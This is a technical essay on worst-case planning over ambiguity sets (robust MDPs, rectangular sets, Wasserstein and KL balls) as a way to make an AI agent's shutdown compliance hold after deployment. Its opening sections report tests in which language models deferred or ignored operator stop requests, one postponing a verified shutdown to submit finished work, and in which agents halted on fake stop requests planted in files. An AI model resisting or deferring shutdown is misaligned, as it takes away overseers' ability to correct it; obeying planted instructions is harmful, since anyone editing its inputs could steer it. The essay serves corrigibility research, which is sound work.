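# Worst-case planning over ambiguity sets and shutdown behavior that holds in deployment

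## What is being proposed, and what would it have to guarantee?

Worst-case planning is a family of methods for choosing how an agent should act when its designer does not know exactly how the environment will respond. The methods come from operations research and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward). The designer specifies a set of possible environments and looks for the behavior that does best in the least favorable one. AI safety researchers face a similar problem, because an agent that accepts shutdown in training may resist it when deployed in a different environment. One proposed remedy is to have the agent train or plan against the worst environment in a set around the training environment, in the hope that it will still accept shutdown after deployment.

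Suppose developers train a coding agent to stop when an operator presses a button. In training, the button always sends the same signal, usually early in a task. The company that deploys the agent has no button. When the bug fix is complete and only the submission remains, an engineer types a message telling the agent to halt. The agent's behavior in training doesn't show whether it learned to stop when people ask or only to stop on that signal when little work is at stake.

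Parts of this case have appeared in tests of current systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions, varied their wording and timing, and gave seven language models a way to verify that the request came from the trusted operator. In one test, the model Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of software tasks and in 11.7% on another. Later requests did not always lead to more failures. Across all models, the failure rate on the first set rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, while on the second it peaked around the middle. These results show that a good record in one setting did not guarantee a good record in another, but the tests do not track what shutdown training each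 model had received, so they cannot establish that a learned response failed to transfer.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the general disposition at issue its name. A corrigible agent, as the paper defines it, tolerates and preferably assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too. Most goals give an agent a reason to do the opposite, since it can score higher on almost any measure of success by staying on. Soares and colleagues also rejected the obvious fix of penalizing interference, because the agent would still have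 a reason to look for forms of interference that the penalty does not cover.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. This problem does not include repairing a broken button or passing the disposition on to successor agents. In the paper's set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case a press comes with some probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability, or try to cause it, which raises the probability.

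The competence requirement is meant to exclude trivial solutions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) discusses one such solution, an agent that receives negative reward at every moment except when it is off. This agent goes straight to the off state, so it is fairly safe but of little use.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes two changes that suit the coding agent's case. It replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown request, which may or may not come through a button, and it applies the requirement to stated circumstances instead of to all circumstances at once. Here, compliance means stopping work when a shutdown request arrives, without having interfered with the request or the off switch. Compliance is only part of corrigibility, because an agent could comply every time and still lie to its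 operators about its work.

### Environments, policies and sets of models

The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a transition kernel P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the coding agent, a state might record how much of the task is done and whether a request is pending. Another state, "off", would be one the agent can never leave.

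A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 if γ = 0.9 and 100 if γ = 0.99. If the off state gives no reward and the designer adds none for stopping, an agent that is shut down loses all the reward it would still have received, and this loss is larger when γ is higher.

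Developers train the agent using a nominal model, a kernel that comes from data or a simulator's code. Return depends on the kernel in a complicated way, and Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well under the estimated kernel may not do well under others, even close ones. Shutdown behavior can also fail under small changes. Gunter and colleagues construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change to the environment creates a state that closely resembles "off" but has an exit, and a policy that goes there never properly shuts down.

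The robust approach replaces the single kernel with an ambiguity set 𝒫 of kernels, which many papers call an uncertainty set. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the set by a nominal kernel at its center, a measure of distance, and a radius. One of Grand-Clément's examples contains every kernel whose entries are each within ε of the estimated ones. If the nominal model gives a 2% chance that a request reaches the agent during a given step, and ε is 0.01, the set covers chances from 1% to 3%.

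Other constructions include rectangular sets, which let the worst case vary separately from state to state, and Wasserstein balls, which limit how much probability can move and how far. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) centers the set on the training kernel and seeks a policy that earns a fair reward in every target environment inside it. It also notes that an arbitrary set can make the optimization computationally intractable, and that a well-designed one can keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

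### Two ways to score the worst case

The usual criterion is maximin return, which picks the policy whose return in its worst model is highest:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel to keep the return low.

The main alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret across a finite set of candidate MDPs is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's regret in a model as the best return attainable in that model minus the return the policy gets there.

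The two can give different results for the coding agent. Suppose the stop request has just arrived and the designers do not know whether operators accept work submitted after it. In the strict model operators discard such work, and in the lenient model they accept it. The returns below are invented.

| Policy | Return, strict | Return, lenient | Worst return | Regret, strict | Regret, lenient | Largest regret |
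|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Finish first | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under maximin return, the agent stops, because its worst-case return is 3 if it stops and 2 if it finishes first. Under minimax regret, it finishes first, because its maximum regret is 1 if it finishes first and 6 if it stops. Letting the agent choose by a weighted coin changes little. It still always stops under maximin return, and it finishes first with probability 6/7 under minimax regret.

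Whether maximin return favors shutdown depends on the rewards and the models. If the return from stopping in the strict model were 1 instead of 3, maximin return would select finishing too.

The standard complaint about maximin return is that it yields overly conservative policies, as in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020). It can also be too lax. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes sets that contain an impossible environment, such as a maze whose walls cut the agent off from its target. Every policy scores zero there, so if no policy can score below zero anywhere, every policy is optimal by the maximin standard, including one that pursues the wrong thing in all the solvable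 mazes. Minimax regret avoids this problem because regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable return, which makes it zero for every policy in the impossible maze. But calculating regret requires knowing the best attainable return in each model, and Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient general method exists.

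### The target

Fix a class 𝒟 of deployment environments in advance, and a tolerance δ. The proposal would have to deliver a policy with the following property:

for every environment E in 𝒟, Pr(non-compliance in E) ≤ δ

An agent is non-compliant if it keeps working after a genuine shutdown request arrives, or if it interferes with the request or the switch beforehand. Interference has to count even in runs where no request arrives, because otherwise an agent that blocked every request would never be counted as non-compliant.

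The word "genuine" also matters, because an agent that stops for fake requests could meet the target and still be stopped by anyone who can edit a file it reads. Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read during a task, and gave the agents no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

The bound applies to each environment separately, so results can't be averaged across environments to meet it. At δ = 1%, Qwen's 0.9% on one set of tasks would pass, but its 11.7% on the other would fail. The 0.9% is itself an average over 50 tasks and six wordings of the request, so it could hide a failure if each combination of task and wording is a separate environment in 𝒟. Requiring δ = 0 is unrealistic for language models because, as Gunter and colleagues observe, a system that samples its output typically gives every action a nonzero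 probability.

A condition of almost this form already exists in work on shields, mechanisms that block an agent's unsafe actions. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) require the probability of breaking a safety rule to stay below a threshold whatever kernels an adversary picks from the ambiguity set. They build the set from sampled transitions so that it contains the true kernel with a stated confidence, and the safety guarantee then holds in the true environment with the same confidence. Their samples come from the environment the guarantee covers, but a developer worried about deployment shift, meaning any difference between training and use, has samples from training and perhaps none from deployment.

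### Planning against the worst case and training against it

An agent can plan for the worst case during deployment, as the driving agent in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) does for every decision. That agent keeps an ensemble of learned models, scores each candidate plan using the model that rates it lowest, and adjusts the plan to raise that lowest score.

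Training against the worst case produces only a finished policy. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms, describes two main routes. Some methods change what the agent learns from its experience, for instance by valuing each action according to the worst transition kernel in the ambiguity set. Others change the experience itself, by having the agent practice in environments that the trainer randomizes or a learned adversary disturbs. Either way, the adversary is absent when an engineer types an unfamiliar stop message. A run-time planner would at least evaluate that message when it arrived, provided its models represent such messages. A trained network's response depends on its existing weights and may reflect goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

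### Three premises

For a trained policy, the target follows if three things are true:

1. Deployment lies in the set: every environment in 𝒟 is a member of 𝒫.
2. The worst-case optimal policy complies: in every model in 𝒫, it fails to comply with probability at most δ₁.
3. Training finds a policy close to that optimum: in every model in 𝒫, the trained policy's probability of non-compliance exceeds the optimal policy's by at most δ₂.

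Together, these premises give the target with δ = δ₁ + δ₂. A run-time planner needs the same premises, with search error in place of training error.

Choosing a larger radius is sometimes enough to ensure containment, but it only changes the probabilities of events that the training model already represents. The kernels in an ambiguity set share one list of states and actions. If the model has a state for "button pressed" and none for "typed message telling the agent to halt", no radius will include the typed message. Results for robust methods in other domains also give some reason for caution. Across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, Chen and colleagues found that robust methods beat standard ones on average, that both deteriorated markedly as the shifts grew, and that the kind of shift a method was meant for did not reliably predict where it helped.

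The proposal is most easily misread on its premise about the optimal policy. Worst-case optimization protects return, which does not ensure that the agent complies with shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, the agent has an incentive to prevent the button press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high. Pessimism about the kernel is not guaranteed to balance these incentives. The premise also has to hold in every model in the ambiguity set, whereas the maximin objective depends only on a policy's lowest return across those models.

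Training algorithms can offer closeness to the best return, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues model as finding any policy whose return is within ε of the best. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and typed stop requests occur in one training episode in a thousand. A policy that ignores every request loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may produce that policy. If an adversary sought out those episodes, ignoring the requests would lower the return far more, which is much of the appeal of worst-case training.

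A small loss of return implies that non-compliance is rare only if each lapse reduces the return enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that, for a single-step decision, the probability of a corrigibility failure is at most C times ε. Here ε combines errors in the learned objective and in planning, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three margins by which the reward favors safe conduct. If each margin is 0.1, C is 30, so an ε of 0.001 still allows a failure probability of up to 3%.

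The remaining sections test these three premises, starting with their shared assumption that it is possible to compute the worst model in a set and the best policy against it.

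## How is a policy planned against the worst model in a rectangular set?

Finding the policy with the highest maximin return requires two nested optimizations. The inner minimization finds the model in which a given policy has its lowest return, and the outer maximization compares policies by those lowest returns. The candidates include policies that depend on the full history and policies that randomize their actions.

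When the transition kernel is known, there is always a best policy that takes a fixed action in each state, and standard algorithms find it efficiently. With an arbitrary ambiguity set, the best policy may depend on the agent's history, and even finding the worst kernel for a given policy can be intractable.

### Why arbitrary sets are hard

Suppose the coding agent has to run its tests on one of two servers. Exactly one of them works, and the set contains one model for each possibility. The agent chooses a server at every other step, and on the step after each choice it receives a reward of 1 if the tests ran and 0 if they did not. Without memory, its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. With memory, it can toss a coin once, learn from the result which model it is in, and use the working server from then on, which raises the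 guarantee to about 4.29. The structure of this example comes from Grand-Clément; the servers and the discount factor are invented.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors to show that evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. A fast method for this task would also solve the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

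To see the connection, let each node be a state and give the agent only one action, so it has nothing to decide. It earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node and 0 elsewhere. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along the network's edges, but the probabilities of moving into each node from all the nodes must also add up to 1. To keep the return low, the adversary has to keep the agent away from the starting node for as long as possible.

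In a network of n nodes, the extra rule limits the average time between visits to n steps. Irregular gaps only help the agent, because with discounting an early visit adds more to the return than an equally late one takes away. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that value only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time. The adversary can arrange this only if the network has a round trip through all n nodes. So anyone who could quickly check whether the worst return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) could quickly solve the puzzle.

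The extra rule causes the difficulty by making the probabilities at each node depend on those at the others, so the adversary cannot choose them one node at a time.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

In a rectangular set, the choice of next-state distributions in one state does not restrict the choice in any other. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the designer lists the possible next-state distributions for each pair of state and action, and every combination of one entry from each list is a model in the set. In an s-rectangular set, the designer makes one list for each state, and each entry gives the distributions for all the actions in that state together, so the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

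In the two-server example, an s-rectangular set can require that exactly one server works, because the actions for both servers belong to the same state. But an (s,a)-rectangular set that allows each server to be down must also allow both to be down at once.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces work on robust MDPs from its start in the 1970s. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that (s,a)-rectangular problems always have an optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness, and that a version of the standard planning algorithm finds it. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved hardness results for general sets and extended much of the favorable theory to s-rectangular sets.

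Ho and colleagues use s-rectangular sets that give the adversary a budget for each state, which limits the sum of its deviations from the nominal model over all the actions in that state. An adversary that uses most of the budget to make one action worse has little left for the others, so the resulting policy is less conservative.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the best return that the agent can guarantee from state s onward. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, these values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

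v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the list of distributions for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The equation breaks planning over whole futures into one-step problems. For each action, the agent finds the distribution that gives the lowest total of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state, then takes the action whose lowest total is highest. For an s-rectangular set, the agent instead chooses a probability for each action, and the adversary then chooses the distributions for all the actions together.

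The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, an operation that brings any two guesses at v closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then for a fixed action and a fixed distribution the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, since the rewards are the same and the future values are multiplied by γ. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen that gap. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which is below 1.

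Robust value iteration uses this fact to compute the solution:

1. Start with any guess, such as a value of 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected sum of reward and discounted value.
3. Give each state a new value, equal to the best of these worst cases.
4. Repeat until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a round. The values that entered that round are then within ε of the solution.
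5. In each state, choose the action that did best in that last round. This policy's guaranteed return is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

An invented example has three states: the coding agent's software build is working, the build is broken, or the agent is off. While the build works, the agent can make small edits, which earn a reward of 4 and never break the build. It can also rewrite a module, which earns 5 but breaks the build with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. When the build is broken, the agent can only attempt a repair, which earns nothing. The repair succeeds half the time, and otherwise the operator switches the agent off for good, with no further reward. The discount factor is 0.5.

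| Round | Small edits | Rewrite, worst case | Value, working | Value, broken | Value, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Limit | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

In round 1 all future values are 0, so only the immediate reward matters and rewriting looks better. In round 2 a working build is worth 5 and a broken one 0, so the worst probability of a break is the highest one allowed, 0.5. Rewriting is then worth 5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0) = 6.25. Small edits are worth 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so the agent switches to them and keeps choosing them in later rounds. After this round, a broken build is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 5) = 1.25. By the contraction argument, the error after two rounds is at most 2, a quarter of the initial error of 8, and the actual error is 1.5.

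An agent that planned with the middle probability, 0.3, would keep rewriting. That policy returns about 8.16 if 0.3 is correct and about 7.27 if the true probability is 0.5, while small edits return 8 in both cases.

A policy that is optimal from one starting state can do anything in states it never reaches. If stop requests never arrive in any of the models, for example, the agent's response to one has no effect on its return. A rectangular set that is closed (and, in the s-rectangular case, convex) has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and value iteration approximates such a policy. A policy that is optimal from every state also acts optimally when a stop request is waiting, provided that the designer included that state, but whether that means stopping depends on the rewards.

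### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The theory also requires an s-rectangular set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Memory helped with the original two-server set because that set had only two members. If the designer adds the mixtures, the adversary can pick a model in which each server works half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and tossing a fair coin at every choice is optimal.

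In an s-rectangular set, the best policy against the worst model may have to randomize. Suppose an agent must choose between two servers whose probabilities of working always add up to one. If it always uses the first server, it earns nothing in the worst model, where that server never works. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, it gets a working server half the time in every model. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the two probabilities can vary independently, so both servers can be down in the worst model. Randomizing then has no advantage, and a deterministic policy is good enough.

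In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent should choose one of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while always choosing the same action guarantees nothing. Random choice could be a problem for shutdown. The theory does not rule out an optimal policy that stops on request only 73% of the time, which would miss any reasonable compliance target.

Random policies also make each round of planning harder to compute. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the planner only has to solve a separate minimization for each action, but with an s-rectangular set it has to solve a small game in every state. Ho and colleagues reduce these games to simpler problems for several common types of set. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and are often slower than ordinary planning by only a logarithmic factor. These results are for problems small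 enough for a computer to list every state, which it can't do for an agent whose state includes arbitrary files and messages.

### One loose wire, two rooms

Planning over a rectangular set is tractable because the adversary can choose the worst case in each state separately. But those worst cases may not all be able to occur together in the real world.

Suppose an agent has one job to do in each of two rooms, with a stop button in each room and both buttons on the same circuit. A loose wire sets off the button in room A with probability f and the button in room B with probability 1 − f. A false alarm prevents the agent from finishing that room's job, after which staff restart it and it moves on. Ignoring discounting, the expected number of finished jobs is (1 − f) + f = 1, whatever f is.

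A rectangular set that covers these possibilities lets the adversary choose f separately for each room. The adversary can then make a false alarm certain in both rooms, which reduces the agent's guarantee from one job to none. If the agent could stay in the corridor and do paperwork worth half a job, the robust plan would be to do that, even though going into the rooms is worth twice as much under every possible position of the wire.

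The guarantee still holds because the larger set contains every real possibility, but the agent is planning around a fault that can't occur. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) says robust MDPs remain challenging even in small domains mainly because it is difficult to build a set that is not too conservative. The performance lost also depends on the radius.

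A shared cause does not always lead to this kind of pessimism. If a short circuit set off both buttons together, the same setting would be worst in both rooms, and letting the adversary choose separately would change nothing. The loose wire leads to pessimism because the setting that is worst in one room is best in the other.

The pessimism may also be appropriate if the fault can move. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that chooses a new model from the original set at every step, after seeing which state the agent is in. The best guarantee against this adversary equals the best that a memoryless policy can guarantee against the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. If the wire could shift whenever the agent changed rooms, false alarms could occur in both rooms, but the rectangular plan is too cautious if the wire stays where it is.

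### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

In general, a planner cannot exclude the impossible combinations and still use the robust Bellman equation. The equation takes the worst case in each state separately, so it gives the same answer for the real positions of the wire as for the larger rectangular set.

Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed set that is convex (it includes all mixtures of its members), the robust Bellman equation gives the correct guarantee for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. A companion result shows that, when such a set has at least two states and two actions, it is s-rectangular if and only if every reward function and discount factor has a single policy that is optimal for all starting distributions, including those that make the starting state random.

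In this sense, rectangularity is the weakest assumption that keeps this kind of planning valid. But the results require the planning to work for every possible reward function, including those whose reward depends on the next state. A weaker assumption may be enough for a designer with one particular reward function.

### Sets that link different states

Researchers have proposed several sets that keep some connection between states and are still tractable under further assumptions.

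An r-rectangular set describes the environment through r underlying factors, each a distribution over next states. The adversary chooses each factor from that factor's own list. For each state and action, fixed, known weights mix the factors into a transition distribution, so one factor, such as a network outage, can affect many states. If rewards depend on the next state, evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor.

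If rewards depend only on the current state and action, planning becomes tractable, but the link between states no longer affects the result. Grand-Clément proves that every policy without memory then has the same worst return as if the adversary could choose separately for each state and action. This is because the worst choice for a factor is the distribution with the lowest expected future value, which is the same wherever the factor appears. Factors can't describe the loose wire either. Their weights are never negative, so a factor that makes false alarms more likely in one room cannot make them less likely in the other.

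The "lightning does not strike twice" model limits how often things go wrong. The adversary normally has to use the nominal kernel P̂, and can depart from it at most k times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures left, j, to the state. While j is above 0, the value is

v(s, j) = max over a of min{ N(s, a, j), W(s, a, j − 1) }

N is the expected reward plus discounted future value under P̂, with j departures still available. W is the lowest such sum over the distributions in 𝒫(s,a), with j − 1 departures left. When j is 0, only N applies.

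This model fits the two-room example. If the nominal kernel has no false alarms and the adversary can depart from it only once, the adversary can spoil one room but not both, so the agent is again sure of one job. But the agent has to know how many departures have occurred. A false alarm would reveal a departure, because the nominal kernel rules false alarms out. If the adversary raised the chance of a false alarm but none went off, the agent could not detect the departure.

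A k-rectangular set, which Mannor and colleagues introduced in 2016, generalizes this idea to other links between states. As the agent visits states, it learns their transition probabilities, which narrow down the possibilities for the unvisited states. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unvisited states, this can leave at most k different sets of possibilities. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because the transition probabilities in visited states don't narrow down those in unvisited ones. The planner adds a label for the current set of possibilities to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

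The method applies to runs of limited length in which the agent visits each state at most once. It also requires the agent to observe the transition probabilities, whereas normally it would see only which state came next. If the loose wire always touches one of the two contacts and never moves, k is 3, because the agent starts out not knowing whether room B has a false alarm, and after room A it knows either that it does or that it doesn't. In that case, seeing whether the alarm goes off in room A is enough to learn the probabilities. If f can be any number between 0 and 1, each value leaves a different possibility for room B, so no finite k is large enough. One visit to room A also does not reveal f.

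## What does a Wasserstein ball around the training environment contain?

The designer of a rectangular set still has to choose which next-state distributions to include for each state and action. Often the set includes every distribution within some distance of the nominal one. The distance measure determines whether the set allows for events that never happened in training, which matter most to a developer worried about deployment.

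### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Derman and Mannor compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. The designer first chooses a distance d(s, s′) between every two states. A transport plan κ(s, s′) gives the amount of probability that moves from s to s′, and the 1-Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

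W₁(P, Q) = min over κ of Σ κ(s, s′) d(s, s′)

When probability is moved to turn P into Q, the amounts assigned from each state s, including any that stays there, must add up to P(s), and the amounts assigned to each state s′ must add up to Q(s′). Probability that stays in place adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q). A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

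Suppose the coding agent sends a job to a server. In the nominal model, the server turns out to be "ok" with probability 0.9, which is worth 10 to the agent, or "slow" with probability 0.1, which is worth 6. The expected value is 9.6. The model also has a state "fail", worth 0, which never occurred in training. (The numbers are invented.)

If the distance between any two states is 1, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move up to 0.05 of probability. Each unit moved from "ok" to "fail" lowers the agent's expected value by 10, compared with 6 from "slow" to "fail" and 4 from "ok" to "slow". The adversary therefore moves all 0.05 from "ok" to "fail", and the expected value falls to 9.1.

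Now suppose the designer keeps the same server and training data but sets the distance between "ok" and "fail" to only 0.2, leaving the other distances at 1. The same radius is then enough to move 0.25 of probability from "ok" to "fail", and the worst case falls to 7.1.

A radius therefore means little without the distances used to define the ball, because halving every distance has the same effect as doubling the radius. The effect of a radius also depends on which Wasserstein distance is used. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance, so when all distances are 1, a radius of 0.05 allows only 0.05² = 0.0025 of the probability to move, and the worst case is 9.575.

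### Putting a price on transport

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, write the adversary's problem for a finite list of states as a linear program over transport plans. The program has an unknown for every pair of states, and a planner would have to solve it for every state and action in every round of value iteration. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number λ, which acts as a price on transport:

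1. Let V(s′) be the value of next state s′. The adversary wants the plan that makes Σ κ(s, s′) V(s′) as low as possible at a transport cost of at most ρ.
2. Remove the limit on cost. Instead, charge the adversary λ for each unit of cost above ρ, and refund λ for each unit below. The adversary now minimizes Σ κ(s, s′) [V(s′) + λ d(s, s′)] − λρ.
3. Without the limit, the adversary can treat each starting state separately. All the probability at s goes to the s′ with the lowest V(s′) + λ d(s, s′).
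4. A plan that respected the original limit pays no net charge, so the minimum in step 3 is never higher than the true worst case. Every price gives a lower bound, and because the original problem is a linear program, the best price gives the exact answer.

The result is

min over Q in the ball of E_Q[V] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λρ + E_P[ min over s′ of V(s′) + λ d(s, s′) ] }

where P is the nominal distribution of s. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give the same formula for continuous states. They also show that, if values lie between 0 and B, the search can stop at λ = B/ρ.

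With all distances equal to 1, the expression in braces is 0.9 × min(10, λ) + 0.1 × min(6, λ) − 0.05λ. Its maximum is 9.1, at λ = 10. If "ok" and "fail" are instead 0.2 apart, the first term becomes 0.9 × min(10, 0.2λ), and the maximum is 7.1, at λ = 50. The maximizing λ is also the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows, so an extra 0.01 of radius lowers the agent's worst case by 0.1 in the first example and 0.5 in the second.

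If the planner settles on a poor λ, its bound is too pessimistic but still valid. Missing the worst s′ in the inner minimum is less safe, because the result may be too high and the agent may then receive a lower return than the planner computed. This is a real risk when there are too many states to check one by one.

### What a Kullback–Leibler ball leaves out

Many robust methods measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

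KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) log( Q(s) / P(s) )

This is infinite if Q gives any probability to a state that has none under P. Every distribution in a KL ball around the nominal distribution therefore gives "fail" zero probability, however large the radius, so the worst case in the server example cannot fall below 6. The dual formula also shows this. The worst case over a KL ball of radius δ is the highest value over λ of −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ, and the expectation includes only states with positive probability under P. The worst case would therefore be the same if a failure reduced the agent's return by a million.

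At a KL radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise the chance of "slow" from 0.1 to about 0.21, which lowers the expected value to about 9.17. This is close to the 9.1 from the first Wasserstein ball only by coincidence. Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii under different measures need not describe comparable changes. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove that once the KL radius reaches −log of the smallest positive nominal probability, the problem becomes planning for the worst path the nominal model allows, so raising the radius further has no effect. In the example, this happens at a radius of ln 10, or about 2.3, where the worst-case value is exactly 6.

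A designer could get around this by giving "fail" a tiny nominal probability. But if that probability is one in a million, raising it to 5% takes a KL radius of about 0.49, compared with a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 when all distances equal 1.

Like Wasserstein balls, total variation balls include distributions that put probability on unseen states. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It equals the 1-Wasserstein distance when every two distinct states are 1 apart, so it also gives 9.1 in the example. But it treats all unseen states as equally close, while a Wasserstein ball lets the designer specify which ones are near.

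There is no general recipe for choosing these distances. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) suggests using route length between two places for navigation, distances based on joint movement for robot arms, and distances between learned features when observations are complex. It lists a badly specified distance among the modeling choices that can make these methods fail.

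For the coding agent, the unseen state might be a typed message telling it to halt. Suppose the model includes this state, but the agent saw only button presses and ordinary comments in training. A distance based on wording might put the message close to ordinary comments, so that even a small ball would include environments with a noticeable chance of receiving it. A distance based on the operator's intent would put the message close to a button press. A small ball could then include environments where typed messages replace button presses, but these might have few typed requests at moments when nobody would have pressed the button. Bisimulation distances, which compare states by their rewards and transitions, raise a separate problem with states that only resemble shutdown.

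The designer has to choose among these distances before knowing which unfamiliar states the agent will encounter in deployment. Even if the designer chooses well, the adversary will send the typed message only if this lowers the agent's return.

### Balls around distributions over whole kernels

The balls so far surround the next-state distribution for one state and action. In a distributionally robust MDP, the transition kernel is random and the designer is unsure of its distribution, so the Wasserstein ball surrounds a distribution over kernels instead. For example, if developers estimate a separate kernel from each of 20 recorded sessions, the nominal distribution gives each kernel a probability of 1/20, and the ball also contains nearby distributions over kernels. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2020) presents this approach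 as less conservative than ordinary robust planning, which uses no information about how likely the different kernels are.

This added layer makes little difference when nature draws a new kernel at every step, because the agent's return then depends only on the average kernel. Suppose half the kernels give a 10% chance of failure and half give 30%. The agent faces a 20% chance of failure at each step, and it cannot tell this apart from a single kernel with a 20% chance.

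Grand-Clément proves that, if the distributions in the ball can vary separately from state to state, their average kernels form an s-rectangular set. If that set is also closed and convex, the distributionally robust problem has the same solution as an ordinary robust MDP over the average kernels. For a 1-Wasserstein ball around N estimated kernels, the adversary can shift each kernel by a different amount, as long as the average shift in each state is at most the radius. The set consists of the means of the shifted kernels.

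This construction measures distances between kernels, not between states. Grand-Clément and Kroer use standard norms, such as the sum of the absolute differences between two kernels' probabilities. Under that norm, moving probability from "ok" to "fail" produces the same distance as moving the same amount from "ok" to "slow". A designer who believes that "ok" and "fail" are close cannot express this with such a norm. With a single estimated kernel and a single action, the set is just a total variation ball.

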